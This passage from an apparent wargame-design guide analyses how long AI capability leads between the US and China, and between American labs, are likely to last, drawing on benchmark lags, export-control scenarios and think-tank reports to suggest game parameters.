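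Finally, a lead may be too brief if the game never lets AI speed up research. You can see this in the score sheet when the gap keeps shrinking at the old rate after labs build systems that can do their research, so the player who got there first has no advantage in the next stage. The rule that lets the closure rate change sign can correct this, because the gap can then widen.

It is best to correct these problems one at a time and repeat the test after each change, because two of them can cancel out. A game with one lab per country and only public models might have the right average lag, but it would still give players the wrong idea of how leads end.

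### The case for short leads

People who expect short leads can point out that American labs have repeatedly matched one another within months, and that Chinese labs have matched every American level up to 155. Rivals also kept catching up as the leaders spent more. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, above scaling01's preliminary 155.5. By Epoch AI's score, K3 passed GPT-5.3 Codex a little over five months after the OpenAI model's release.

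Some measures suggest an even smaller gap. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. But a small percentage lead can correspond to a long delay. In mid-March, the best American model on the Epoch index was about 7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, but an American model had first passed that Chinese model's score more than seven months earlier. China has also never led on that index.

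Earlier technologies also give some support to the idea that leads fade. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. Sytsma gives the general economic argument that early advantages tend to wear away because rivals can invest, imitate and move resources. However, the four-year gap between the atomic tests would be a very long time in an AI game.

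The main weakness of this case is that followers caught up under conditions that may not last. They could rent foreign data centres, query the leaders' models and download strong open ones. If governments and companies cut off that access, past lags would be a poor guide to future ones.

### The case for durable leads

Anthropic makes this case in *2028*, which describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops distillation and speeds up the use of AI at home and in allied countries. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing. When American labs make a large advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

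In the second scenario, Washington does little or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and military. Its companies also win customers abroad with cheap models that run on older chips. The United States keeps its lead in capability but gains little advantage from it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it competes with the Chinese labs it wants the government to restrict and would benefit if more countries bought American AI. But the argument depends mostly on chips, and outsiders can check some of the figures about them. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

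The earlier formula for the cost of following gives a rough check on the 12 to 24 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *F* each year, a follower with one eleventh of the leader's compute reaches the same level after

lag = 12 × ln 11 ÷ ln *F* months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with one eleventh of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 26 months |
| 10 times | 12.5 months |
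| 20 times | 10 months |

Anthropic's range is plausible if the United States gets and keeps an elevenfold advantage. The calculation assumes that labs in both countries use the same share of their national computing power for training, and that the follower can learn the more efficient methods. A country that concentrated its chips in one project could do better than the calculation suggests.

Anthropic also expects a lead in chips to reinforce itself. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI that does research would speed up this process. Withheld models could add to the lead without outsiders noticing. With Mythos Preview included, scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year, compared with 16.2 and 13.8 for the Chinese labs Z.ai and Moonshot. At those rates, Anthropic would gain about 9 points a year on Z.ai. Those trends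 are based on a small number of models, and Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 without Mythos Preview.

The evidence so far doesn't confirm any of this. The lag between countries was 8.0 months at a score of 150 and 7.1 months at 155, so it wasn't growing. Anthropic would reply that the loopholes are still open. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close one of them, remote access to chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill by May. The claim is hard to test until the policy changes. The strongest evidence for it would be a lag of more than a year at the levels China reaches after the loopholes close.

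### What a long lead would let a country do

Even a two-year lead may not let a country impose anything on its rival. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubts that dominance would follow automatically. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail.

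A game can represent this by giving each state a conversion time, the delay between having a capability and benefiting from it:

lead in power = capability lag + follower's conversion time − leader's conversion time.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If the United States takes 18 months to put a new system to use and China takes 12, the American lead in power lasts only one month. If the times are reversed, it lasts 13 months. China gains ground in Anthropic's second scenario by putting AI to use faster. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly recommends that the United States prepare for a marathon of spreading AI through its economy instead of a sprint to AGI.

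Nuclear weapons also limit what a leading country can impose on its rivals. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. A country with a huge advantage in AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. A game could rule out conquest as a reward for a capability lead while giving each team a different private estimate of how long the lead will last. Some teams might then attack because they wrongly believe they would otherwise be conquered.

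CNAS divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, and both have it. In a game, the lag between the two countries sets the length of the third phase. Most games about the United States and China put the Americans ahead when that phase begins, but CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first. Running a session with the starting positions swapped would show whether players who defended a lead as harmless still think so when they are behind.

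RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, so it doesn't depend on winning or on slowing anyone down. A designer could give the trailing side this option by letting it use actions to build resilience, with each action cancelling one thing the leader could otherwise impose. If resilient followers usually survive a two-year lead with their independence intact, that lead isn't durable under the game's rules.

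### Different answers for labs and states

The case for short leads is much stronger between American labs. Export controls don't separate them, and each can use its own AI to speed up its research. A withheld model might add a few months to a lead, as Mythos Preview did. Since GPT-4, the lag between the first two labs to reach a level has never exceeded 5.3 months in either list. A game that lets one American lab lead all the others for two years should therefore include a reason, such as a merger, a government takeover or research that AI has sped up enormously.

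There is a reasonable case for both short and long leads between the United States and China. The record supports a lag of six to eight months, but a large and lasting advantage in chips could produce a lag of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It is better to run the game once with leaky controls and a seven-month lag, and once with tight controls and an 18-month lag, than to use a 13-month average that represents neither future well. A two-year lead between states is the longest that someone could defend for 2028, and the game should also allow the shorter leads that have been normal so far.
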